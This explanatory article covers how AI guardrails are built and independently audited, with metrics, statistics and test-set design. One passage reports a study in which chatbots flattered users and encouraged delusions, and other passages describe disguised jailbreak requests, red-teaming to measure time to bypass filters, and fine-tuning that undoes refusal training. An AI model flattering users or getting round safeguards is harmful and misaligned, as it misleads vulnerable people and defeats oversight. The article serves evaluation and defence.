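# Independent auditing of AI safety guardrails and vendor control of the tests

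## What guardrails are and who can check them

A guardrail is any technical measure meant to stop an AI system from giving harmful output or taking harmful actions. Companies that sell AI systems fit several guardrails to each one. Other companies sell guardrails separately, for businesses to add to chatbots they already run. Both are vendors, and both publish claims about how much harmful use their guardrails stop. A deployer is an organisation, such as a bank with a customer-service bot, that builds a vendor's model or guardrail into its own service. It can trust the vendor's claims or look for someone able to check them.

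The vendor usually controls most of what a checker needs, including the system itself, permission to test it and the records of how it behaves in use. Sometimes the vendor also has final approval over the checker's report.

### One request through a chatbot

Developers build some guardrails into a chatbot during training, before anyone asks it for help with something like writing malware. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes the common methods. Developers may filter dangerous material out of the training data. They then use refusal training, in which they collect examples of harmful requests paired with refusals, train the model to imitate them, and use human or AI ratings of its answers as a reward signal for more training. Refusal training changes the model itself, so every copy of the model includes it.

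The request about malware first reaches an input filter. In many services this is a guard model, a separate classifier or language model that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, such as Google's ShieldGemma or Meta's Llama Guard. A developer can also ask an ordinary language model whether a text is harmful, or use a probe, a small classifier that needs little compute and works from the chatbot's internal computations instead of its text. If the filter flags the prompt, the service can return a stock refusal without passing the request to the chatbot's model. A milder response is to add instructions to the system prompt, the text that sets up the model's behaviour before the user's message. According to *Building safeguards for Claude*, Anthropic can do this when a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, and in a narrow set of cases it stops the model from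 responding at all.

If the prompt gets through, the model answers or refuses according to its training. An output filter then checks the answer. In some systems it does this while the model is still producing the answer, so the service can cut it off partway. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the company merged its input and output filters because an answer can look harmless until it is read alongside the question.

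The remaining layer monitors accounts and works more slowly. Some misuse is visible only as a pattern across many messages, so vendors keep logs, search them later and send doubtful cases to human reviewers. Vendors can end a user's session or, in severe cases, report the user to the police. Anthropic runs fast classifiers in real time and more powerful ones offline. It also gives some users access to models whose output these classifiers do not restrict, so two people who send the same prompt to the same model may face different guardrails.

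The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, sorts safeguards by purpose in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. System safeguards, such as refusal training and filters, apply to people who already have access. Access safeguards keep dangerous people from getting access, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two kinds effective as new attacks appear.

Vendors stack these layers because each has known weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum notes that further training on a few dozen harmful examples can undo refusal training, and that a model trained too strongly to refuse will turn down legitimate medical questions. A stricter filter likewise catches more misuse but blocks more innocent users. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, presents model training, blocking and monitoring together as "defense in depth".

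### Guard model, model or whole system

With so many layers, a statement that a guardrail stopped 95% of harmful requests could describe a guard model alone, the chatbot's model alone, or the complete service.

Researchers test a guard model on its own, without a chatbot, by giving it texts they have already labelled harmful or harmless and comparing its labels with theirs. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers this way, including both purpose-built guard models and general language models instructed to do the same job. The study measured how much harmful text each system flagged, how much harmless text it flagged by mistake, how long it took and how much it cost.

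Testers measure a model's own refusals by sending it harmful prompts without a filter and counting how often it complies. HarmBench and JailbreakBench are well-known collections of prompts for this purpose. People sometimes run the same prompts through a guard model and report the result as the guard's score. Waibl and colleagues object that the prompts in such collections were often found by searching for whatever worked against one particular model, so the guard's score partly reflects that model.

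A test of the whole deployed system sends prompts to the service as a user would and records what comes back. Testers can run such a test without planning to. For *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (2025), outside researchers sent prompts through OpenAI's API, the interface that other software uses to reach a model. The API rejected a large portion of them as policy violations. The researchers inferred that something had blocked these prompts before they reached the model, and counted them as safe outcomes. They concluded that they had tested OpenAI's API as a whole rather than o3-mini alone.

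How far apart the parts of one system can be is the subject of Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. They put a guard model in front of two chatbot models and sent disguised harmful requests, 100 in each run. Whenever the guard blocked a request the system returned a fixed refusal text and the chatbot never ran, which let the researchers count the guard's blocks separately from the chatbot's own refusals. They ran three versions of the test:

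| What the guard model received | Blocked by the guard, per 100 | Refused by the chatbot, per 100 | Guard's share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the harmful content | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as an attacker would send it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The last version cannot occur in real use, because no attacker supplies the plain request. Yet Zhang and colleagues point out that all three versions would look identical in an ordinary results table. They add that a system whose guard contributes nothing may still be safe, since the chatbot's training may provide the protection. But a deployer who bought that guard because of the combined figure, and attached it to a chatbot that refuses less, would get much less protection than the figure suggested.

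Test results can also differ between a vendor's API and its chat website, even when both nominally offer the same model. Researchers mostly test through the API because it is easier to automate, while the public mostly uses the website, where the vendor may add system prompts and filters. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions through both to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and copying the website's settings as far as outsiders can did not reliably close the gap. Most of the questions tested general ability, so the study is only indirect evidence about guardrails. Vendors also do not disclose exactly which model version answers on the website.

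*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT on 401 prompts from two bias and safety benchmarks, by both routes, with and without web search, three times each. When ChatGPT refused a prompt in one setting, it often answered it in another. The accuracy score would not have shown this, because its formula leaves out refusals.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found that neither the API nor the chat window was consistently more cautious, so testers cannot apply a standard correction for the route they use. The team held 56 long conversations in which a simulated user showed signs of delusion or conspiracy belief, and graded the replies for behaviour such as flattery and encouraging the delusion. The older ChatGPT-4o scored almost twice as badly through the API as in the chat window. ChatGPT-5 showed a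 smaller gap in the opposite direction. When the team tested one API model again two months later, its behaviour had reversed. A test result therefore applies only to the system, access route and date tested.

Testing guardrails one at a time is still useful because it shows which one is weak. The Frontier Model Forum recommends doing this and also testing them together, which can reveal failures that don't appear in the separate tests. A claim about what users can get out of a service requires the combined test.

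### Independent, open and proprietary

Writers on the subject use "audit", "evaluation" and "verification" loosely. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, offer definitions that are worth keeping. Verification is confirming whether a specific claim is true. Evaluation is measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party, in order to give others assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. The audits that they propose for leading AI companies also require access to non-public information. (Several of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have a professional interest in the idea.)

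Verifying a guardrail requires a testable claim, which names the system and the misuse in question, could be refuted by some observable result, and can be checked by someone outside the vendor with enough access to look for that result. The AI Security Institute's advice to developers starts with stating such a claim. A rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks doesn't establish whether they can, so the institute asks developers to restate it as a requirement that the safeguards prevent these attacks, and to specify which attackers they have in mind.

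A test is independent if the vendor does not decide its criteria, staff, funding or publication. Independence comes in degrees, because a vendor may decide one of these and not the others. A test is open if other people can get its method, its metrics and enough of its material to repeat it. In proprietary verification, by contrast, the vendor or its contractor keeps the method, the data or the results private.

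Independence and openness can each exist without the other. A government institute can choose its own criteria and use public money, yet keep its prompts secret so that attackers can't use them. A vendor can publish the code, data and scoring rules for a test of its own product, which lets anyone repeat the test, but the vendor has still chosen which weaknesses to look for. Waibl and colleagues mention the AI Guardrails Index, a comparison of 24 systems published by a company that sells guardrails and whose own products lead most categories. The ranking may be accurate, and readers could check it if they had the materials to rerun the comparison. If they suspect that the categories favor the publisher, however, someone else would need to choose the categories.

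A test can also be only partly open. *BELLS-O* has no guardrail vendors among its authors, and its code is public, but people must apply for the test data, some of which consists of genuinely harmful answers.

### Five decisions

Any verification involves five tasks: writing the pass criteria, picking the test material, granting access, paying for the work, and deciding what the public gets to read. Vendor control means that the vendor does some or all of them. OpenAI has published more than most companies about how it divides these tasks between itself and others.

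Control of the criteria and material varies even within one company. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes open-ended work in which outside teams apply their own methods. It also describes a review for gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI released for download, in which outsiders commented on experiments that OpenAI had designed and run. OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations and gave its reasons for rejecting others. This review was a practical arrangement because few outsiders have the computing resources to repeat such experiments, but it left OpenAI in control of the criteria and material. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set metrics and criteria.

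Access determines whether outsiders can test a model's guardrails and which version of the model they test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety policies, quotes OpenAI's policy that it will work with outside testers of its safeguards if it deems that a release warrants this, and describes the step as apparently optional. OpenAI provides models that are public or ready for release by default, but for some biological and cybersecurity work it has supplied versions both with and without safety measures. Testing only the version without them shows what the model could do if misused, but not whether the guardrails work.

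The company offers all its outside assessors money or free use of its models as compensation, and some decline. It says that this compensation never depends on the results. That rules out rewarding assessors for favorable results, but they still have an interest in being hired again. Partly for this reason, Brundage and colleagues call for other ways of funding audits.

The contract excerpts that OpenAI has released require assessors to submit their work for written approval before publishing it. Confidential information includes the output of unreleased models and anything the assessor made or discovered by using them. One excerpt exempts academic work on model versions already open to the public. Other arrangements divide decisions about publication between the companies and the assessor. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote the public text of its *Frontier Risk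 Report (February to March 2026)*, and the participating companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose.

The division can vary between schemes. In November 2026 OpenAI began giving staff from four outside organisations access to some of its internal systems, under rules set out in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Critics in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the access too narrow. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

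### Why vendors want control and outsiders object

Vendors have commercial reasons to keep details of their guardrails and tests secret, but they also have security reasons that their critics share. A detailed account of where a filter fails helps anyone trying to get past it. Test material can itself be dangerous, so independent researchers restrict it too. OpenAI says that it reviews assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that non-disclosure agreements let it share more with assessors than it otherwise could. Brundage and colleagues, who argue for much more outside scrutiny, accept that many safety details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

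Outside critics object that a company judging whether its own system is safe enough to release has an incentive to approve it, because it is racing competitors to release it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. Readers of the published result cannot tell whether someone softened or withheld a bad finding. Outsiders also cannot simply run the test themselves. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reports a review of seven major developers' policies, which found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside testing. Leading companies' terms of service prohibited much of it, and some companies had suspended the accounts of researchers who reported flaws. The same companies advertised the results of their internal safety tests without releasing versions that others could reproduce.

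## Turning a safety claim into numbers that can fail

The AI Security Institute recommends that developers evaluate their safeguards, its word for guardrails against misuse, in five steps:

1. State the requirements that the safeguards must meet.
2. List and describe the safeguards planned for the finished system. Some details are commercially sensitive, and the developer need not share all of them with everyone involved.
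3. Gather evidence that the safeguards work. People can try to break through them (red-teaming), or testers can run fixed sets of prompts or automated attacks. Third parties should either collect this evidence or assess what the developer has collected.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since new attacks can defeat safeguards that worked at release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write out the justification. The institute sees value in having outsiders review it and in publishing a version, redacted if necessary.

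The developer controls the whole process. It sets its own requirements, which it can take from its safety policies, and judges its own evidence at the last step. How much an outsider can check therefore depends on how precisely the developer wrote those requirements.

### A claim that a test could refute

Take the claim "our filter blocks dangerous requests". If a tester gets a dangerous request through, the vendor can reply that it meant a different kind of request, that only an expert would have thought of this one, or that no filter is perfect. A testable version rules out these replies in advance by naming the threat actor, the content, the metric, the threshold and the date:

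> Throughout December 2026, the input filter on this service, at its standard setting, flags at least 95% of English-language requests for help writing malware when people with no security training disguise those requests using publicly known methods. It flags at most 0.1% of harmless requests.

The threat actor here is an untrained person, so a professional's success would not refute the claim. "Untrained" needs a definition. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a novice as someone with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. The content is malware, and the tester needs a written rule for borderline requests, such as a student asking how a famous virus spread. The metric covers only the filter, so a request the filter misses counts as a miss even if the chatbot refuses it. The claim has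 two thresholds because a filter could reach 95% by flagging nearly everything. It has a date because the vendor can change the filter at any time.

### From guardrail strength to real-world risk

This claim doesn't show that 95% is enough. To choose that figure sensibly, the vendor would have to know how much harm the other 5% could do. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* is about matching thresholds to levels of risk, and it presents the work of Clymer and colleagues as one way to do it.

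Their example is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. It concerns a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that the assistant with its safeguards adds less expected harm than a fixed threshold, measured in a unit such as deaths per year or financial damage.

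The developer first measures how many hours of work it takes to get around its safeguards. Experts on the threat write a set of requests that someone trying to cause the harm would need answered. A red team then tries to get the answers from the safeguarded assistant, and the developer records how many requests each member has fulfilled after each hour. It grades the answers from 0 (no help) to 1 (as good as the assistant would give without safeguards). Bans would constantly interrupt this work, so instead of enforcing them, the developer tells red-teamers when they would have lost an account and adds the time needed to get a new one, which it measures in a separate test.

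These hours go into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, which estimates how much the assistant adds to a risk that already exists. It uses three curves, each giving a novice's chance of success after spending a time t on the project:

- N(t), with no AI assistant
- U(t), with the assistant and no safeguards
- S(t), with the assistant and its safeguards

Experts estimate the first two curves, and the red team's results turn the second into the third. If a novice makes Q requests a day and needs E(r) days in total to get r requests past the safeguards, then

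S(r/Q + E(r)) = U(r/Q).

In words, safeguards delay a novice's progress without otherwise changing it. Suppose that a novice makes ten requests a day and, after 100 requests, has a 4% chance of success. Without safeguards this takes 10 days. If evading the safeguards for 100 requests takes another 40 days, the novice reaches the same 4% after 50 days, and many people would have given up by then. The model accounts for this with T, the time that different people are willing to spend. With *a* attempts a year and an average damage of D for each success,

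added risk = a × D × (average of S(T) − average of N(T)).

The developer releases the assistant only if the added risk is below the threshold, and keeps testing afterwards. If the estimate starts rising towards the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which someone publishes a method that defeats the safeguards for every request. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so responding within a month was fast enough. They acknowledge that the one-month period is arbitrary and would be too long for harms that need only a few days or a few requests.

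An outsider who wanted to check such a calculation could supply only some of the inputs:

| Input | Who can supply it |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year, damage per success, time people will spend, chance of success without AI | Outside experts, with wide uncertainty |
| Chance of success and requests per day with the unrestricted assistant | The vendor, or outsiders to whom it gives a version without safeguards |
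| Time needed to evade the filters and refusals | The vendor, or outsiders with permission to attack the service |
| Rules for banning accounts, and how quickly the vendor fixes weaknesses | Only the vendor |
| Whether the tested safeguards match those in use | Only the vendor |

Clymer and colleagues describe the model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. Expert assessment is the only evidence listed for several claims in the argument, such as the claim that the harmful requests are representative. Choosing pessimistic values at every step would guard against underestimating the risk, but they warn that too much pessimism amounts to "crying wolf". Because the assumptions are separate and visible, an outside critic who thinks novices are more patient than the vendor assumes can change that one input and see whether the conclusion still holds.

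How long a guardrail takes to break is also more informative than whether anyone can break it, since someone usually can. The AI Security Institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, but the effort needed to break them varied. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart, and for some kinds of request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one as the other.

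### The basic metrics

Most published guardrail tests report simpler numbers based on four counts. True positives (TP) are harmful items the guardrail flags, and false negatives (FN) are harmful items it misses. False positives (FP) are harmless items it flags, and true negatives (TN) are harmless items it lets through.

| Metric | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, or recall | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | Share of harmful items flagged |
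| False-positive rate | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | Share of harmless items flagged |
| Precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | Share of flagged items that are harmful |
| F1 score | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | A single score that is high only if precision and recall are both high |
| Attack success rate | Successful attempts ÷ all attempts | Share of attempts that get harmful output past all guardrails combined |

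The first four describe a filter or guard model that labels texts. Attack success rate describes a complete system, and it depends heavily on what the tester counts as an attempt. If each try has an independent 5% chance of success, a tester who allows one try per request will report 5%. A tester who allows 20 tries, and counts the request as a success if any of them works, will report 64%.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares this mistake to judging a new medical treatment by its two-year survival rate and the old one by its three-year rate. They argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity. The tests must share a definition of success, a range of harmful goals, assumptions about the attacker's resources, and a rule for combining repeated tries. The scoring must also be accurate,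 which is hard with a judge model. The judges in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) passed 16.4% of hazardous responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones.

Developers count different things in their own reports. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined published results at or near zero from several companies. For one result, OpenAI counted repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 tries at each. In a report on Google's Gemini, a challenge counted as a success if any try worked, with 5 to 30 tries depending on the challenge's complexity.

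Latency and cost also help determine whether anyone will use a guardrail. Latency is the delay it adds to each request, and cost is what a deployer pays to check a given number of requests. Waibl and colleagues measured both. Average latency can hide occasional long waits, so testers should also report the delay for the slowest few percent of requests. If a guard model is accurate but slow or expensive, a deployer may use it on only a sample of the traffic, and its detection rate then applies only to that sample.

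### Moving the threshold

Many guard models score each text, and the vendor or deployer chooses the threshold above which the system flags it. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. One detector therefore has many possible detection rates, each with its own false-positive rate.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, show how large the differences can be. They tested detectors that look for signs of an attack in a chatbot's internal computations, using twelve families of published attacks. To set a threshold, they ran harmless prompts through a detector and chose the score that only 5% (or 1%) of them exceeded. They did this first with tidy prompts from a curated collection and then with prompts that real users had typed. These are the results for one detector on the chatbot model Llama-2:

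| How they set the threshold | Real users' harmless prompts flagged | Attacks detected (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Curated prompts, aiming for 5% false positives | 23.6% | 96.5% |
| Real users' prompts, aiming for 5% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
| Real users' prompts, aiming for 1% | 1.4% | 12.5% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise the first row as 96.5% detection with a threshold set for 5% false positives. Once deployed, the detector would flag almost a quarter of ordinary users' prompts, because they look less like the curated prompts used to set the threshold than the vendor assumed. Across four chatbot models, the same detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of real users' harmless prompts when its threshold was set this way.

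A small change in the threshold can also greatly change the detection rate. For one family of attacks on Llama-2, detection rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. These were research detectors tested on fairly old chatbot models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current commercial products. The tests also used existing attacks that nobody had adapted to the detectors, so a determined attacker might do better.

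All three rows of the table have the same AUROC, 0.935. This popular summary score is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It combines performance at every possible threshold, including many that would flag too many innocent users to be practical. Some of the internal detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested had AUROCs above 0.95, but none caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average when the target was 1% false positives.

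F1 hides the trade-off differently, by combining recall and precision into one score. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails on harmful and harmless texts from eight fields. On the finance texts, Meta's LlamaGuard 2 and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail had nearly equal F1 scores, 64.6 and 64.1 out of 100. But LlamaGuard 2 caught 82.8% of the harmful texts, while Bedrock caught only 53.0%. The F1 formula then implies a precision of roughly 53% for LlamaGuard 2 and 81% for Bedrock. A bank worried about missing fraud would pick LlamaGuard 2, and a bank worried about annoying customers would pick Bedrock, but neither could make that choice from the F1 scores alone.

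Plain accuracy, the share of all items labelled correctly, can be worse. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts. The LlamaGuard models let through 97–99% of the harmless prompts but caught only 4.5–21.8% of the harmful ones. Because most of the test prompts were harmful, missing them lowered the models' accuracy. In real traffic, where harmful requests are rare, the same models would score high accuracy. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a filter that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate.

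The remedy is to report the detection rate at a stated false-positive rate, along with the threshold. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports detection at false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. *Gate AI* (2026) publishes one threshold and uses it for every test set. That threshold has the best F1 score among those that keep the overall false-positive rate at or below 1%. The paper sets the limit there because users reportedly start to ignore the alarms or work around the detector above about that rate. Some uses need a much lower limit. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) cites privacy research that measures detection at false-positive rates below 0.1%. The paper also found that letting a model reason before it labels a text can raise its accuracy but lower its detection rate at such low false-positive rates.

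Outsiders often cannot make such comparisons. Kang and colleagues note that many commercial guardrails, including Microsoft's and Amazon's, return a verdict without a score. A tester who sees only verdicts cannot work out how the guardrail would behave at thresholds the vendor doesn't offer, so has to report results at the available settings.

### When harmful requests are rare

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low. Suppose that a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful, and that its filter has a detection rate of 95%. There are 1,000 harmful requests and 999,000 harmless ones. The middle column shows what happens at 1% false positives, and the last column shows a filter with a tenth as many:

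| | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 950 | 950 |
| Harmful requests missed | 50 | 50 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 9,990 | 999 |
| Precision | 8.7% | 48.7% |

At a 1% false-positive rate, more than nine in ten alarms are false. If the service blocks every flagged request, it turns away about ten innocent requests for each harmful one. If it sends flagged requests to human reviewers, the reviewers spend most of their time on innocent people's messages. Improving detection barely helps, because a filter that caught all 1,000 harmful requests at the same false-positive rate would have a precision of only 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% raises precision to 48.7%, which still leaves about half the alarms false.

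In general, if h is the share of requests that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = (h × d) ÷ (h × d + (1 − h) × f).

Precision thus depends on the traffic as well as the filter. Benchmarks often contain roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. On such a benchmark, the filter in the middle column would have a precision of 99% and an F1 score of 0.97. The same filter would have an F1 score of 0.16 on the service's real traffic. Detection and false-positive rates don't depend on h, so they are better suited to comparing results from different tests. They can still change if the harmful or harmless requests are of a different kind, as they did for Tehabsim and colleagues.

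Usually only the vendor or deployer can estimate h, because only they see the traffic. An outside tester can calculate precision for several plausible values of h and let the deployer pick the one that fits. When a vendor advertises precision or F1, readers also need to know the share of harmful items in its test.

### How much a sample can prove

Every rate in a test comes from a limited number of prompts, and another set of the same size would give a slightly different result. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It is a range calculated in such a way that, over many repeated tests, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formulas. For a rate p measured on n independent items,

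standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), and the interval is p ± 1.96 standard errors.

The malware claim sets a threshold of 95%. If the filter flags 192 of 200 harmful prompts, it scores 96% and seems to pass, but the interval runs from about 93.3% to 98.7%, so the true rate could well be below 95%. If it flags 1,920 of 2,000, the interval is 95.1% to 96.9%, and the test supports the claim. Before testing, the vendor and the tester should agree whether a pass requires only a score above the threshold or an interval that lies wholly above it.

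Results for small categories are the least certain. Young's test of 1,445 prompts had a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points either way, but the margin for the 145 new prompts was 8.2 points. A vendor that divides a test into 20 kinds of harm and reports each one to a tenth of a percent is probably reporting a good deal of noise.

The standard error formula breaks down when a test finds no failures, because it gives a standard error of zero, as if the true failure rate were known exactly. A better method is to find how high the true failure rate could be before a clean result would be surprising. If each of 300 independent attacks has a probability p of succeeding, the chance that none succeeds is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is just under 1%. So a guardrail that stopped all 300 attacks may still let through about 1 in 100. A common shortcut, the rule of three, puts the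 upper limit after zero failures in n attempts at about 3 ÷ n.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this reasoning to well-known collections of harmful prompts. Finding no harmful outputs in 520 prompts is consistent with a true rate as high as 0.57%, and finding none in 2,100 with a rate as high as 0.14%. If a model gives harmful output once in 1,000 prompts, a test with 313 prompts has a 73.1% chance of finding none. To bring that chance below 5%, the tester needs about 3,000 prompts. The same arithmetic applies to the second half of the malware claim, that the filter flags at most 0.1% of harmless requests. To show this, the tester needs about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms, or more prompts if there are any.

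A "0%" reported on its own is therefore hard to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance* points out that, without the number of attempts and a rounding rule, it might not mean zero failures, because 4 failures in 1,000 also round to 0%.

These calculations account only for sampling error. They assume that the test prompts are a random sample of the requests the guardrail will face, but attackers don't choose prompts at random. Someone who finds the one prompt in 100 that works can send it repeatedly or publish it. Zero failures in 300 prompts puts an upper bound on how often attacks like those in the test succeed, but not on how often a persistent attacker does.

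### Comparing two guardrails

When two guardrails have each labelled the same prompts, the prompts that both got right or both got wrong say nothing about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the disagreements. If guardrail A alone was right on b prompts, and guardrail B alone was right on c prompts, the test statistic is

(b − c)² ÷ (b + c).

If the guardrails were equally good, b and c would be about equal, and a value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

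Suppose that A catches 900 of 1,000 harmful prompts and B catches 920. If B caught everything that A did and 20 more, then b = 0 and c = 20, and the statistic is 20, which is strong evidence that B is better. If A caught 70 prompts that B missed, and B caught 90 that A missed, the statistic is only 2.5, and the difference may be luck. The two detection rates are the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell the cases apart without the results for individual prompts. A vendor that publishes only totals prevents others from running the test. (In the second case, a deployer might also consider using both guardrails, since each catches many prompts that the other misses.)

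*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) compares its own classifier with the guard model WildGuard on one test set. Only the classifier was right on 554 prompts, and only WildGuard was right on 83. McNemar's statistic for these counts is about 348, far beyond what chance could explain. On the same set, the difference between the classifier and another guard model, PromptGuard, could have been due to chance.

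It is best to run the test separately on harmful and harmless prompts, because a guardrail that flags almost everything will win a combined comparison if most of the prompts are harmful. Testers who compare many products also need stronger evidence for each difference. Young compared ten guard models, which made 45 pairs. If all ten had been equally good, about two pairs would still have appeared to differ at the usual 5% threshold by luck, so Young divided the threshold by 45, lowering it to about 0.1%.

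### Variants of one prompt

All these formulas assume independent items, and test sets often contain far fewer of those than their size suggests. A tester might write 30 harmful requests and disguise each in 100 ways, making 3,000 prompts. If the guardrail stops them all, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1% on its failure rate. But a guardrail that recognises a request in one disguise will often recognise it in the others. In the extreme case, where all variants of a request succeed or fail together, the tester has only 30 independent results, and the upper limit is about 10%. The correct limit lies between these two figures, depending on how closely the variants' results agree.

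Miller proposes treating related questions as a cluster and calculating the standard error from the clusters. On one reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, this made the standard error three times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses another method, repeatedly drawing whole questions at random, with all their paraphrases, and recalculating the result to see how much it varies. It also cites a 2026 finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40–60% too small. In a report for the American standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) propose fitting the results with a statistical model that also estimates how difficult each test item is.

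Repeating a prompt has the same limitation. Because chatbots give varying answers, several tries produce a better estimate for that prompt, but they don't show how the chatbot would respond to requests the tester never wrote.

Tehabsim and colleagues encountered the problem in published test data. One family of attacks in their collection had 500 prompts, nearly all built around the same harmful request. The detector caught 11.4% of these on Llama-2, but that rate might have been specific to the one request. The researchers then built a new set of 850 different requests disguised in the same way, and the detector caught 11.2%. The two rates were close, but the 500 prompts alone could not have shown that the result would hold for other requests.

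## Building a test set that the guardrail has not already seen

A tester who needs several thousand independent prompts has to write, collect or generate them, then decide which ones a guardrail should flag. These choices can affect the score as much as the guardrail does. The prompts should also be new to the guardrail, because a high score on familiar prompts may only show that its developer trained it on the test.

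### Choosing the prompts

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot safety benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit whose board has members from universities and from small and large companies. The benchmark covers twelve categories of harm, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy and hate. Every category has the same number of prompts, so the category scores are about equally reliable, but defamation counts for as much in the overall grade as weapons of mass destruction. The benchmark leaves out some harms, including social bias and inaccurate medical advice.

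Every AILuminate prompt is designed to draw out a harmful answer, and the grade depends on the share of answers that break the rules. A chatbot that refused every request would therefore get the top grade. A tester also needs harmless prompts to measure false positives.

Harmless test prompts are most useful when they resemble the harmful ones. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested guard models with harmful prompts from one public collection and harmless prompts from another, a record of real conversations with chatbots. Young also took most of the harmless prompts from ordinary chats. A guard model could do well on such a test by recognising the style of each collection, without judging the requests. A tester can prevent this by writing pairs of harmless and harmful prompts on the same subject, such as a question about storing pesticides safely and a request for help poisoning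 someone with them.

Borderline cases need written rules. AILuminate's raters judge answers, not prompts, and they accept common knowledge. They also let a character in a story say things that a chatbot may not say to a user. Medical or financial advice passes if it comes with a disclaimer, even if the advice is wrong. Another tester might fail a dangerous recommendation despite the disclaimer, and readers can spot such differences only if both testers publish their rules.

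Prompts can come from people paid to write them, from existing collections or from a language model. MLCommons hired three suppliers from more than 25 candidates and required them to supply new prompts that they could not sell to anyone else. Existing collections show what people actually typed, but the prompts are often old and already public. Language models produce prompts cheaply, but the results can be repetitive, and a chatbot may have an advantage on prompts it helped write. MLCommons allowed suppliers to use language models if they recorded this for each prompt. Testers can also paraphrase machine-made prompts, as Waibl and colleagues did for *BELLS-O*.

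### Labels and languages

Each item then needs a label. For the examples used to train AILuminate's scoring system, three people rated each answer and the majority decided. Wu and colleagues also used a majority vote, but among three language models, and called in human experts only when no model in the majority could quote a passage to support its verdict. This saves work, but if the models share a mistaken idea of what is harmful and can quote a passage to support it, no human sees the item. One of the three models came from Alibaba, which also makes a guard model in the same test. Ghosh and colleagues use several models to score answers, partly because a single model might favour its own developer's products.

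Testers usually report agreement between labellers as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

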